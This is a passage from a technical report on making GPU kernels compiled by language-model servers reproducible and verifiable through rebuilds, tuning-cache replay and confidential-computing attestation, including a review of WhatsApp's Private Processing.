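vLLM stores the output of `torch.compile` under `~/.cache/vllm/torch_compile_cache` and reuses it the next time the server starts. vLLM calls a start with an empty cache a cold start and one with a full cache a warm start. An operator can copy the directory to other machines to avoid repeating the work. A draft change to vLLM from April 2026, by the developer zou3519 (2026), in *[torch.compile] Add compile-only mode*, would make this easier with a `vllm compile` command that fills the cache and does nothing else.

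Moving compilation to a build machine gives the operator a fixed set of files to publish and sign. Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026) presents Model Cache Vault, a tool that packages Triton or vLLM caches as container images that the operator can sign. If no prebuilt image suits the hardware, the server compiles its own kernels. Red Hat considers this an advantage because deployment can still go ahead, but it is a weakness for a verifier because a valid signature on the cache does not establish that the server used it.

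vLLM has a stricter option. If an operator sets `VLLM_FORCE_AOT_LOAD`, the server must load its compiled model from disk and stops with an error if it can't. (AOT stands for "ahead of time", but in vLLM's usage this can mean during warm-up, just before the first request.) The release notes for vLLM 0.20.0, from April 2026, list support for combining this kind of compilation with batch-invariant mode, in which the other requests in a batch do not affect a result. Neither feature covers kernels that another library compiles for itself.

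### SGLang and TensorRT-LLM

SGLang, another open-source language-model server, has a similar mix of compilers. A feature request from March 2026, SGLang's *[Feature] Unified JIT / Precompilation Cache Directory* (2026), lists three main stores of compiled code:

- Triton's cache, normally in `~/.triton/cache`
- Inductor's cache, by default in a directory under `/tmp`
- a cache in `~/.cache/deep_gemm` for DeepGEMM, a library of matrix kernels that compiles at run time

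If Inductor runs first, it can also redirect Triton's cache to its own directory, so kernels that Triton compiles later end up under `/tmp` too. SGLang has a setting to override Triton's location, but only some launch methods apply it. The request is to put everything in one directory so that operators can manage and reuse it. Anyone hashing the compiled kernels would then no longer have to find all the directories first.

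NVIDIA's language-model server, TensorRT-LLM, used to depend on TensorRT engines that users built before deployment, but NVIDIA has been removing that method. A pre-release from April 2026 added warnings that the TensorRT parts were deprecated. By late July, NVIDIA had removed their C++ modules and stopped installing TensorRT in the container images. These removals had only reached pre-releases, as the latest stable version was still NVIDIA's *tensorrt-llm 1.2.1* (2026), released in April.

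The newer TensorRT-LLM runs models through PyTorch and does more of its compilation and tuning on the server. The July release notes list changes to the autotuner's warm-up, early compilation of some DeepGEMM kernels, and new attention kernels, also compiled at run time, for image and video models. A company that followed NVIDIA's current direction would no longer give the clinic the digest of a single engine, because it would have kernels from several compilers, some of them created only once the server started. Prebuilt TensorRT engines remain relevant for other kinds of model and for embedded devices.

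### Two kinds of variation in XLA

XLA is the compiler behind JAX, a machine-learning framework from Google. The OpenXLA project maintains XLA, and its documentation distinguishes variation during compilation from variation during execution. This distinction also applies to other compilers.

Variation during compilation comes from autotuning. XLA chooses among candidate kernels, including ones from cuBLAS, Triton and its own code generators, by timing them on the GPU. OpenXLA lists heat, changing clock speeds and operating system scheduling as possible disturbances to these timings. Compiling one graph twice can therefore produce programs that add numbers in different orders and return slightly different results. XLA can save its choices for later compilations, but according to OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)*, this is off by default and users must make sure that saved results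 come from the right version of XLA.

A program's output can vary between runs even if its bytes never change. One example is scatter, which adds values to positions in an array. When many threads add to the same position, they use atomic additions to avoid overwriting each other's results. The order of these additions is not fixed, so the rounding can differ.

If three threads each added one of the BF16 numbers from Yuan and colleagues' example to the same position, the result would depend on whether the thread with 1 went first or last, even with the same machine code and inputs.

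A verifier would detect only the first kind of variation by comparing digests, but could see differences from either kind by comparing outputs. XLA has settings that suppress both kinds, though they usually reduce speed.

Atomic additions are probably a minor problem for language models. Horace He points out that computing a model's output usually involves none. The 80 different answers he got came from changing batch sizes.

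### Kernel selection on the user's GPU in TensorRT-RTX

TensorRT-RTX, NVIDIA's version of TensorRT for consumer graphics cards, splits compilation into two stages because consumer software has to run on many models of card.

According to NVIDIA, the first phase translates the network into an engine file that works on several RTX models. This phase usually takes 20 to 30 seconds and at most about a minute. The second phase runs on the user's machine at the first inference and selects the kernels and compiles them for the GPU, typically in under five seconds.

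PyTorch's *Engine Caching* states that TensorRT-RTX does not autotune. NVIDIA's *TensorRT-RTX 1.3 Release Notes* add that a timing cache, the file in which standard TensorRT saves its measurements, has no effect on the engine. Timing noise therefore cannot change the engine file, which makes it a better candidate for a reproducible build than a standard TensorRT engine. But a matching digest would be weaker evidence of what the server runs, because the file does not contain the final kernels.

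Those kernels can also depend on the requests. If a model accepts inputs of different sizes, TensorRT-RTX can start with general fallback kernels and generate specialized ones in a background thread. For example, the fallback kernels process the first picture of an unusual size, but a specialized kernel may be ready when another of that size arrives. NVIDIA advertises this as adaptive inference, with performance that improves as the application runs. PyTorch's *Runtime Settings (TensorRT-RTX)* lists three choices for when this specialization happens: lazy, eager and none. With "none", the server should keep using the fallback kernels.

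TensorRT-RTX can save its compiled kernels in a runtime cache. In PyTorch's integration, the program writes this cache to disk when it discards the compiled model. A server may not do this until it shuts down. Until then, the file may lack kernels that are already running, so a hash of it may not cover every kernel in use.

A verifier also can't assume that a server uses the cache it was given. NVIDIA's *Working with Runtime Cache* explains that TensorRT-RTX checks whether the cache is compatible, including whether the TensorRT-RTX and CUDA versions match. If a check fails, TensorRT-RTX ignores the cache and compiles new kernels without raising an error. The application's log or an unusually slow first inference may be the only signs.

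### Translation of PTX by the driver

The GPU driver can generate new machine code when a program starts, even if the program doesn't use a machine-learning compiler. Executables built with nvcc, NVIDIA's ordinary compiler for GPU programs, can contain PTX, which the driver translates into SASS if no cubin in the executable fits the GPU.

In an example from NVIDIA, a developer compiled a hello-world program without specifying a target GPU and ran it on an RTX 4000 Ada card, which has compute capability 8.9. The executable contained a cubin and PTX for compute capability 5.2, the lowest the compiler supported. That cubin cannot run on an Ada GPU, so the driver must have translated the PTX when the program ran.

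In such cases, the driver is part of the compiler. Updating it can change the SASS even if the application stays the same, because the new driver may include a newer translator. To regenerate the code, an auditor needs the executable, the same driver version and the same type of GPU. Developers can avoid this translation by including a cubin for every GPU they intend to use.

Triton produces a cubin for the GPU in the machine, so it normally avoids this too. FlashInfer and other libraries may use either method, depending on how their developers packaged them.

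### Different bytes without any tuning

Compiled files can differ even when every kernel choice is fixed. In the forum thread *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a developer reported that nvcc from CUDA 12.6 produced a different file each time it compiled the same four lines of source code. The code contained one constant and no kernels, so there were no kernel choices to vary.

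The constant was in an anonymous namespace, a C++ feature that makes names private to one source file. To prevent clashes with other files, nvcc gives the namespace a unique internal name. That name ended in 37308 in the developer's first build and 37378 in the second, so the file's SHA-256 digest changed. When the developer removed the anonymous namespace, the digests matched.

The developer had also used an option that keeps intermediate files, because nvcc could otherwise put random file paths into the output. Random paths and names do not affect the calculation.

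According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Features Archive*, version 12.9 added an option that replaces the random numbers in symbol names with a value the developer chooses, so that repeated builds can produce identical PTX and object files. Developers have to turn the option on and give each source file a different value. They would have to do this for every compiler call, including any that a library such as FlashInfer makes when a server starts.

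Debian has found similar variation in ffmpeg, a video conversion program that can use the GPU for some operations. Reproducible Builds' *Notes for ffmpeg* records that PTX files in version 6.1.1 differed between builds for reasons nobody had yet determined. The random names in nvcc could explain this, unless the GPU code was compiled with Clang, which ffmpeg also supports. Autotuning is an unlikely explanation, because these kernels come from ordinary source files and PTX is only the intermediate form.

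### When each toolchain generates code

The table lists default behaviour where the documentation gives one. An operator can change most of the storage locations.

| Toolchain | When it generates GPU code | What can vary | Where it stores the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorRT | Usually before deployment; also inside a running PyTorch program | Tactics and data layouts chosen by timing | Engine file; PyTorch's optional engine cache is in `/tmp/torch_tensorrt_engine_cache` |
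| `torch.compile` in vLLM | At start-up, unless the cache is full | Tile sizes and warp counts, if tuning is on | `~/.cache/vllm/torch_compile_cache` |
| Triton kernels outside `torch.compile` | When the program first needs a kernel, or during warm-up | Configuration, if the kernel's author requested tuning | `~/.triton/cache`, or under `/tmp` if Inductor redirects it |
| FlashInfer in vLLM | At start-up, if it has to compile from source | Possibly symbol names and file paths from nvcc | `~/.cache/flashinfer` |
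| DeepGEMM in SGLang | During warm-up or at first use | Set of kernels, depending on the shapes in use | `~/.cache/deep_gemm` |
| XLA | Usually when the program first runs a function | Kernels chosen by timing; separately, the order of atomic additions during execution | Memory; tuning results go to disk only if the user names a location |
| TensorRT-RTX | Portable engine before deployment, kernels during inference | Kernels for the GPU model and the input shapes it has received | Engine file and an optional runtime cache |
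| Driver translation of PTX | When the program loads GPU code | SASS, depending on the driver version and GPU | Memory and the driver's own cache |
| nvcc | Usually before deployment | Random symbol names and temporary file paths | Object files, cubins and executables |

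## Making a tuned build repeatable

Timing noise changes a compiled file only because the compiler uses the timings to choose between kernels. If a company saves the choices from its first build, later builds can replay them, and an auditor no longer has to reproduce the company's timings. The auditor then also needs the file of saved choices, and has to check whether anything else in the build still varies.

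Steadier timings help less than replay. NVIDIA suggests locking the GPU's clock frequency before a build and timing each tactic more times. In the earlier example, where single runs vary by 1%, if two tactics differ by 0.9%, going from 4 runs to 16 would cut the chance of picking the slower one from about one in ten to one in 180. But if they differed by only 0.1%, the builder would still pick the slower one in about 39% of builds, even with 16 runs.

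FlashInfer's *Autotuning* gives an example of a gap that small from its own tuner, in which the winner took 1.25184 milliseconds and the next best of 352 candidates took 1.252848, or 0.08% longer. FlashInfer can treat candidates within a chosen tolerance as tied and prefer the one that comes first in a fixed order. But it times them again before deciding, so separate processes can still choose differently.

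### TensorRT's timing cache

TensorRT's timing cache records how long each tactic took for a given layer configuration, so a later build can look up these times instead of measuring them again. Shafi and colleagues describe two builds that chose different kernels for the same layer. If the second build had used the first build's cache, it would have compared the same times and chosen the same kernel.

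An editable version of the cache also lets a developer set the choices by hand. NVIDIA describes the process for TensorRT 11:

1. For the first build, the developer sets the flag `kEDITABLE_TIMING_CACHE` and keeps the log and the cache file. The log gives each layer's name, its key in the cache, the available tactics and the selected one.
2. The developer loads the cache and calls `ITimingCache::update` to assign a tactic to each layer that should stay fixed. A layer can have only one assigned tactic.
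3. The developer builds again with the same flag and the updated cache, and the builder uses the assigned tactics.

According to NVIDIA's *nvinfer1::ITimingCache Class Reference*, the next build reports an error if a layer cannot use its assigned tactic. If the cache has no entry for a layer, the builder normally times the layer and adds the result, so timing noise can affect the choice of tactic again. NVIDIA's *IBuilderConfig* lists a flag, `ERROR_ON_TIMING_CACHE_MISS`, that makes the builder report an error instead. The cache only supports common layer types, including convolution, pooling, matrix multiplication and layout conversion, so a build with this flag might never succeed if the network has other layer types.

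A company that uses the Global Performance Tuner also has to save the compiler settings the tuner selects. TensorRT accepts these settings as a line of text called a build route, so the company should be able to publish that line along with the cache.

NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about how reliably reusing a timing cache reproduces a build. Its performance guide says that reusing a cache with the same network and configuration can make TensorRT select identical tactics. The class reference for version 10.14.1 lists a known issue, that the same cache "may not guarantee stable engine build reproducibility in all cases". Docs.rs' *ITimingCache* gives a narrower warning for TensorRT-RTX, that tactics and data formats may vary between builds with the same cache if the network uses weak typing. TensorRT 11 no longer has weak typing, so its builds may be more repeatable, but NVIDIA does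 not say whether weak typing was the only cause.

### The IIT Delhi caching experiment

Shafi and colleagues tested replay on their two Jetson boards. They saved the kernel chosen for each layer in a file called `AlgorithmCache.txt` and made TensorRT follow that file in later builds. Without replay, pairs of engines had disagreed on as many as 497 predictions. With replay, the researchers found no disagreements among the three engines for any of the four combinations of board and network they compared.

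Replay also removed nearly all the variation in speed. These are the latencies of three engines per network on the larger board, in milliseconds:

| Network | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.93, 5.34, 6.21 | 3.93, 3.93, 3.94 |
| VGG-16 | 8.82, 11.12, 13.87 | 8.82, 8.82, 8.80 |
| Inception | 15.45, 13.04, 18.22 | 15.45, 15.45, 15.44 |

The engines built with replay ran as fast as the first engine built without it. For Inception, the second engine built without replay had been faster than the first, so replay preserved the slower engine's choices. A company can avoid this by building several engines and saving the choices from the fastest.

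The experiment compared predicted labels, not file hashes. Engines with different kernels can still produce identical labels, as the AutoScheduler engines in the same audit did. The replayed engines probably contained the same kernels, since their latencies were nearly equal. But a timestamp or random name in the file would change its hash without affecting labels or speed.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether TensorRT engines built from the same cache are bit-identical. The test would require only two builds and a hash program. Until someone runs it on a current version, replay in TensorRT is a plausible but unproven way to get matching digests.

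### Replay in XLA and other tools

XLA can save its tuning results to a file with `--xla_gpu_dump_autotune_results_to` and load them with `--xla_gpu_load_autotune_results_from`. In a sample record from OpenXLA's *XLA Tooling*, the entry for one small matrix multiplication describes the GPU and the operation, and gives the run time (31,744 nanoseconds) and the winning settings (32 × 32 tiles, 32 terms per step and 4 warps). The file can be plain text, so an auditor can read every choice.

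By default, XLA tunes any operation missing from the file, as TensorRT does. According to OpenXLA, setting `--xla_fail_on_autotune_cache_miss` makes compilation stop with a `NotFound` error instead, so a build that finishes has not timed anything.

FlashInfer saves its tuning choices in a JSON file, along with the GPU model and the versions of FlashInfer, CUDA and two NVIDIA libraries. If any of these differ when a server loads the file, FlashInfer skips all the saved choices and logs a warning. If tuning is off, it then normally runs default kernels. Users can replace a version number with an asterisk to skip that check, so an auditor should check the file for asterisks.

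Developers can fix the settings of a single kernel too. FlexAttention is a PyTorch feature for writing variants of attention. A guide by drisspg (2025) recommends tuning it during development and then passing the best settings to the compiler in production. The settings become part of the source code, so no separate cache is necessary.

### Turning autotuning off

A developer can also turn off tuning with `--xla_gpu_autotune_level=0`, which makes XLA take a default or the first valid configuration for each operation. A broader setting, `--xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops`, turns off timing-based tuning and avoids operations whose results vary between runs, such as atomic additions. If an operation has no deterministic version, compilation fails.

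TensorRT's nearest equivalent is optimization level 0, where the builder uses the first tactic that runs successfully. The builder ignores any timing cache at this level, so developers cannot combine level 0 with replay.

Inductor has a deterministic mode, which PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* turns on. In this mode, Inductor uses the kernels that PyTorch would run without compilation for matrix multiplication, convolution and attention, instead of tuning its own. For reductions, such as adding up a row of numbers, it picks settings by fixed rules.

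PyTorch's developers tested deterministic mode by deliberately distorting the timing results, as described in PyTorch's *verify determinism with inductor benchmark script*. In the default mode, the distortion changed the numerical results of two of the three models, BertForMaskedLM and GoogleFnet, but in deterministic mode it did not. The third model, DistilGPT2, gave the same results even in the default mode. This is a harder test than repeating a build and relying on timings to vary by chance, but it too compares outputs rather than compiled files.

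The deterministic mode of AMD's training software goes further and turns off both the autotuner and `torch.compile`, according to AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*.

Good measurements of how much this slows inference are hard to find. In the vLLM log from the previous section, falling back to cuBLAS would make the matrix multiplication 23% slower. The whole model would slow down by less, because most of its other work would not change.

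LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a larger average slowdown, 34.35%, for SGLang's deterministic mode. Most of that came from kernels that give the same result for every batch size, and LMSYS describes them as unoptimized. A company that wants only a repeatable build, and not consistent outputs, would avoid this slowdown.

In *TileBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared hand-picked and autotuned settings for 45 GPU operations written in Triton and in cuTile, a similar language from NVIDIA. Tuning sped up the kernels in both languages, but they still fell well short of what the hardware allows. The researchers suggest that how the compiler translates the code and uses memory often matters more than tile sizes. If so, sensible fixed settings may be nearly as fast as tuned ones for many operations.

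Cooper and colleagues tuned their matrix kernels once, then used the same two configurations on every GPU, one for small batches and one for large. Their system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method from Yuan and colleagues that also computes in FP32 but leaves the choice of kernel to NVIDIA's library. Cooper and colleagues also halved the memory traffic for weights, which probably explains most of the gain, so the comparison doesn't measure how much speed they lost by fixing the settings.

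PyTorch's developers have started to track the speed of deterministic mode separately (*Add deterministic mode for benchmark perf tests*), so better figures may follow. Replay is usually the better option for a verifier where the compiler supports it, because the company keeps the speed it gained from tuning.

### What replay does not fix

A program may contain an autotuner that nobody thought to pin. Drisspg found that FlexAttention's gradients, which a model needs only during training, still changed when PyTorch picked random configurations. The main backward kernel's configuration and the generated code were the same in every run. The cause was a small reduction kernel that PyTorch had generated and tuned separately.

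Replay also doesn't remove timestamps or the random symbol names and file paths that nvcc can insert. Developers have to remove these one by one, as the Debian project did with ordinary software. With an open-source compiler such as Triton or XLA, anyone can find the line that writes a timestamp and change it. TensorRT's builder is closed, so if it put a random value in every engine, an auditor could report the problem but only NVIDIA could fix it. A successful rebuild also shows less when the compiler is closed, because the auditor and the company run the same NVIDIA program and a hidden flaw in it would affect both builds.

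The driver is another gap. If it has to translate PTX, the company should publish the driver version as an input to the build.

Rebuilding may also require the right GPU. NVIDIA wrote in 2023 that a full timing cache makes an engine build CPU-only, but it was describing builds on a user's own machine with the target GPU installed. When TensorRT loads a cache, it checks that the GPU's properties match. Developers can override this check with `ignore_mismatch`, but NVIDIA warns that combining caches from GPUs with different properties may cause bugs. An auditor is safest renting the same GPU model.

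XLA is more flexible because its `hlo-opt` tool can compile for a GPU that isn't present, using a text file that describes the GPU and a file of saved tuning results. It can output PTX, which NVIDIA's assembler can turn into machine code for a named GPU. An auditor could do this on an ordinary computer, which would make independent rebuilds much cheaper.

### Comparing files without irrelevant fields

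If two files differ only in fields that have no effect, an auditor can do a normalized comparison by removing or standardizing those fields in both files and hashing the results. In the nvcc example from the previous section, the auditor could replace the random number at the end of each internal name with zeros. The digests would then match if the names were the only difference.

The method is reliable only if the ignored fields don't affect what the program does. Symbol names can affect this, because a program uses them to find its kernels. Suppose a file contains two kernels, one that checks a request against a filter and one that skips the check. If the auditor deleted all names before hashing, an attacker could swap the two names and make the program skip the filter without changing the digest. It is safer to standardize only the random part of each name and leave everything else in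 place.

Whether a hash should include a field depends on what the hash is for. To find a stored TensorRT engine in its cache, PyTorch hashes the structure of the graph with the weights set to zero. The cache can ignore the weights because PyTorch can load the current ones into the engine afterwards. The same hash would not work as an identity check, because a model retrained to give harmful medical advice would match the original.

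Removing the weights is safe if the server also reports their digest and the verifier checks it. For TensorRT, the `STRIP_PLAN` flag leaves replaceable weights out of the engine file.

Normalization is harder for a TensorRT engine than for a cubin, whose sections NVIDIA's tools can display. NVIDIA does not appear to publish a full description of the engine format, so an outsider who finds sixteen differing bytes may be unable to tell whether they are an identifier or part of a kernel. A cautious auditor would treat unexplained differences as relevant.

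Normalization also complicates attestation, because the server reports the digest of the file it loads, and nobody can compute a normalized digest from that. The verifier needs the file itself, or measured software on the server that normalizes the file before hashing it. The company can avoid this by normalizing the artifact before deployment, provided the program still accepts it. The ordinary digest then covers exactly the bytes that the server loads.

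### The saved choices as an input

When a build depends on a file of saved tuning choices, that file is an input, like the model or the compiler version, and needs its own digest. *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning* (2025) recommends storing tuning results outside the deployment, together with everything in the environment they depend on. This is meant to avoid repeated tuning, but a separate file is also easier to publish and hash.

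An auditor can't verify the company's tuning file by tuning again, so everyone has to use that file. FlashInfer's documentation warns that a second run can't serve as a check because it measures again and may choose differently when options are nearly tied in speed. Even two runs that made the same choices could produce different files, since XLA's records include the measured time of each chosen option.

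Using a list of tactics from an untrusted company carries limited risk, because the list contains no code and can only select among implementations that the compiler already offers. It cannot add a backdoor, but a malicious company could still choose slow kernels or ones with known bugs. NVIDIA's advice on accuracy problems lists the builder's choice of a bad tactic for a layer as a possible cause.

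The company could also search for a combination of tactics that favours a particular answer. With two usable tactics in each of 20 layers, there are about a million possible engines, and their outputs differ slightly in rounding. Where two answers are almost tied, one of these engines may give the answer the company prefers. The company would have little control over that engine's answers to other inputs, and no choice of rounding could change the result where one answer scores well above the rest.

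This reassurance depends on the file containing only choices. According to NVIDIA, a TensorRT timing cache by default also includes a compilation cache, which stores code that TensorRT compiled during the build. An auditor who loaded such a file might copy the company's machine code into the new engine instead of recompiling it, and the digests would then match even if the company had altered that code. Both the company and the auditor should set the flag `DISABLE_COMPILATION_CACHE`, which turns this storage off.

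An auditor can also check whether the choices are plausible. FlashInfer records the winner's time, the runner-up's time and the number of candidates, and the auditor can time the same kernels on similar hardware. A recorded winner that is consistently 40% slower than another candidate deserves an explanation, though it might be an honest mistake, such as tuning while the GPU was busy.

### A rebuild procedure for an auditor

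This procedure for a TensorRT engine assumes that the company tunes the network, then builds it again from the saved cache and deploys the engine from the second build. The auditor can then repeat that second build, and neither build uses live timing. The company publishes the model, the builder configuration, the cache and the plugin libraries with their digests, along with the TensorRT, CUDA and driver versions and the GPU model.

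1. Check the digest of every downloaded file. Get TensorRT and the driver from NVIDIA, not from the company.
2. Install the listed versions on a machine with the same GPU model. Leave `ignore_mismatch` off, so that TensorRT rejects a cache from a different kind of GPU.
3. Confirm that the optimization level is not 0, because the builder would then ignore the cache.
4. Build the engine with the editable cache, `ERROR_ON_TIMING_CACHE_MISS` and `DISABLE_COMPILATION_CACHE`. Record the engine's digest.
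5. Build it again on a second machine from a fresh copy of the original cache. During this build, run another program that keeps the GPU busy but leaves enough memory free. If timing still affects the result, this should help to expose it.
6. In a copy of the cache, assign a different tactic to one layer and build once more. The digest should change. If it doesn't, the builder may not be using the cache at all.
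7. Compare the digests from steps 4 and 5 with each other, and then with the digest in the server's attestation.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The build stops because the cache lacks an entry | No verdict; the company has to supply a complete cache |
| The auditor's two engines differ | No verdict; something still varies, and a normalized comparison may identify it |
| The auditor's two engines match each other and the server's | Pass |
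| The auditor's two engines match each other but not the server's | Fail |

A failure does not prove tampering, because the company may have listed the wrong driver or left out a setting. The auditor can ask for a correction and repeat the build. The clinic should not accept the server's digest as a reference value until a rebuild matches. It should treat "no verdict" the same way, because otherwise a dishonest company could escape the check by publishing an incomplete cache.

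The same steps work for XLA with its load option and `--xla_fail_on_autotune_cache_miss`. For a language-model server that compiles at start-up, the auditor has to repeat the steps for each compiler and compare a whole set of kernels.

If replay produces identical files, it saves much work. In the earlier example with 20 near-tied layers, an auditor without the cache needed about 670 builds to match a typical engine. With the cache, the three builds in this procedure would take half an hour at ten minutes each, and the auditor could publish the digest for every other client to use.

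## What attestation records about GPU code, and what deployed services publish

At the end of the rebuild procedure, the auditor compares a digest with the one in the server's attestation, so the attestation must include a digest of the GPU code. A confidential server with an NVIDIA GPU can produce two signed reports. The processor's report covers the software the VM starts with, and the GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware and settings. To report its kernels as well, a service must add their digests itself.

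### The processor's launch measurement

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) explains how launch measurement works on AMD processors. A security processor on the chip hashes the memory pages that hold the VM's starting image. In Meta's system, the resulting launch digest covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, its command-line options and the initrd, a small file system that Linux uses during startup. Every attestation report that the security processor signs for the VM includes this digest.

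The launch digest covers the main file system indirectly, through the initrd, which contains the expected SHA-256 hash of that file system and checks it. Changing the file system would make the check fail, and changing the expected hash would change the launch digest. One digest can therefore cover a long chain of files, provided each stage checks the next before using it.

Such a chain can only include hashes that the operator knew when it built the image, so it leaves out any kernels the server compiles later. A report signed after compilation has the same launch digest as one signed before.

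The machine's operator can also pass data to the VM after the measurement. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, a review of Meta's system that Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to do before launch. They used ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to the operating system and can include small programs. They added a fake device whose start-up program wrote a value of their choice into the VM's memory, and the launch digest stayed the same. Meta then switched to a bootloader that compares the tables with an expected digest, which the launch digest covers.

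### NVIDIA's GPU report

NVIDIA has published few details of how its confidential GPUs work. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the design of the H100 by modifying the open-source parts of its driver and intercepting messages between the driver and the GPU.

A verifier inside the VM first gets a chain of five certificates, which links the individual GPU to NVIDIA's root certificate. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked. It then requests the attestation report, which the GPU signs with a key derived from a secret in the chip.

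The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. A separate block identifies the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware). The verifier uses this information to download signed reference files from NVIDIA, then compares every record with the values they allow. After a successful check, the user can put the GPU into its ready state.

Gu and colleagues mention no record for the kernels that an application loads. They don't explicitly rule one out, but it seems unlikely because the check compares the GPU's records with NVIDIA's reference files. NVIDIA prepares those files for its own drivers and firmware, and it can't list the hash of a kernel that Triton will generate on a customer's server. If one of the 64 records changed with the application, GPUs that haven't been tampered with would fail the check. The check also normally happens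 before any application has sent a kernel to the GPU.

Application kernels reach the GPU as encrypted data. Software in the VM encrypts them and places them in a buffer that the host machine can access. The GPU's copy engine fetches them, checks their integrity and decrypts them into protected memory. If the host changes a kernel on the way, the integrity check should fail. The GPU therefore runs the bytes that the VM sent, but its report does not identify those bytes. (The researchers could not fully assess this path, because NVIDIA's CUDA libraries are closed source.)

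The GPU's attestation report is still necessary. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's VMs switched on the GPU's confidential mode without checking this report. A malicious device could have posed as the GPU, recorded users' messages and passed the work to a real GPU in ordinary mode. Meta fixed this high-severity issue by making the VM shut down if the report doesn't match NVIDIA's reference values or shows a firmware version that Meta doesn't use.

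### Measuring a kernel cache before loading it

An operator that compiles its kernels on a build machine can have the server hash the finished cache at start-up:

1. The build machine runs the server until the cache is complete, packs the cache into one file and records the file's digest.
2. When the VM starts, a loader that the launch measurement covers copies the file into the VM's protected memory. If the loader checked the file before copying it, the host could swap the file between the two steps.
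3. The loader hashes its copy and stops the server if the digest is not the expected one.
4. Software in the VM adds the digest to the data that the processor signs.

The operator could instead put the cache in the VM image, where the launch measurement would cover it. Keeping the cache in a separate file lets the operator update the kernels without releasing a new image and supply a different cache for each GPU model.

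The digest has to cover file names as well as contents, just as a normalized comparison has to keep kernel names. In 2025, Hess and colleagues found that Meta hashed each file in a directory, then hashed the resulting digests in order of file name, leaving out the names themselves. Suppose a cache hashed this way has an unused kernel in file `a` and the attention kernel in file `b`. An attacker renames `b` to `c`, then `a` to `b`. The contents stay in the same order, so the digest does not change, but the server now loads the unused kernel instead of the attention kernel.

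The reviewers recommended packing the directory into an archive that preserves file names, then hashing the archive. Meta left the issue open, partly because the affected files were model weights and prompts, which contained no code. That reason would not apply to a kernel cache, which contains code. The 2026 white paper does not explain how Meta now hashes a package with many files.

A digest computed by software is also less robust than the launch digest. The reviewers warned that an attacker who broke out of an application's container and took over the VM could make the VM report false digests for the container. The attacker could presumably do the same for a kernel cache. The launch digest would remain correct, because the security processor computes it before any of the VM's software runs.

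### Freezing the cache

A server with a measured cache may still compile new kernels during a request, and these will have no digest in the report.

The operator can prevent this by making the cache read-only and disabling every compiler the server could use. A read-only cache alone is not enough, because a compiler can write its output to another directory or keep it in memory. Removing NVIDIA's assembler from the image, for instance, should stop Triton from producing new cubins, but the driver could still translate PTX unless the operator turns that off with a separate CUDA setting. vLLM's option to require a compiled model on disk covers `torch.compile` but not libraries such as FlashInfer.

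When the cache has nothing suitable, a frozen server must reject the request or use a slower general kernel. The operator therefore has to anticipate the shapes users will need and fill the cache in advance. This is relatively easy for language models, since vLLM's compiled code already handles a variable number of tokens.

Freezing also makes the digest easier to interpret. With compilation off, the digest can identify every kernel the server can run, provided the measurement also covers the precompiled libraries, whereas with compilation on it identifies only the kernels available at start-up. None of Meta, Apple or the OpenPcc project says that its service works this way.

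### The kernel cache in WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, but some of its AI features need a model too large for a phone. Meta runs these features, such as summaries of unread messages, in confidential VMs, using a system called Private Processing. A VM called the Orchestrator receives the request and passes it to Predictor VMs, which run language models with vLLM on NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

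Meta publishes digests of the files that make up the system, which it calls artifacts, in a log kept by Cloudflare. The log has a separate namespace for each kind of artifact. Meta lists twelve, including `prod.pc.predictor.cache` for the "LLM runtime kernel cache". The white paper doesn't describe the cache's contents, but they are probably compiled kernels from `torch.compile`, Triton or both, because the Predictor uses vLLM.

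Different parts of the system check different files:

| Component | Which part checks it | Source of the expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, Linux kernel, command line and initrd | The phone or VM that connects, using the launch digest | Cloudflare's log |
| Main file system | The initrd | Hash inside the initrd |
| GPU firmware and configuration | Software in the VM | NVIDIA's reference files and Meta's list of allowed versions |
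| Containers, models, prompts and the kernel cache | Software in the VM, then the phone or VM that connects | Package manifest and Cloudflare's log |
| Kernels compiled after start-up | No check described | None |

The white paper gives one process for all the artifacts that a VM loads separately, and it includes the cache among them:

1. Meta archives the artifact for researchers and sends its digest to Cloudflare.
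2. Cloudflare adds the digest to the log with a time and a sequence number, and returns a signature. Meta calls this signature a transparency proof and stores the digest with the artifact.
3. When the VM starts, the host places the artifact, its manifest and its proof in a shared folder. A package loader inside the VM hashes the artifact and compares the result with the manifest and the proof.
4. When a phone or another VM connects, an attestation agent inside the VM creates a new key pair. It collects the proofs for everything the VM has loaded, along with a random number from the connecting side. AMD's security processor signs a report with the launch digest, a hash of this collection and a hash of the new public key.
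5. The connecting side checks the report's signature, the random number and every proof. It refuses the connection if a proof belongs to the wrong namespace or has expired, or if Meta has revoked the artifact.

Expiry rules differ between namespaces. Meta releases a new VM image every week. Each image expires within weeks, while models last for months. Meta does not give an expiry period for the kernel cache.

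Meta can add an artifact to a revocation list if it finds a fault before the artifact expires. It publishes a new list every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list is valid for 24 hours, so a server can conceal a revocation for only about a day.

These rules depend on the time, so a dishonest host could try to set the VM's clock back to make an expired artifact valid again. To prevent this, the VM gets an authenticated time from the network when it starts, then counts forward using a processor counter that the host can't change.

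The phone probably does not check the kernel cache itself, because it connects to the Orchestrator and applies the rules for that service, while the cache belongs to the Predictor. The Orchestrator checks the Predictor's attestation before sending it anything. The phone therefore relies on the Orchestrator's code to reject a bad cache, and it identifies that code when it checks the Orchestrator. Users can also export a report with attestation information for every VM that processed their request.

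### Whether outsiders can get the cache

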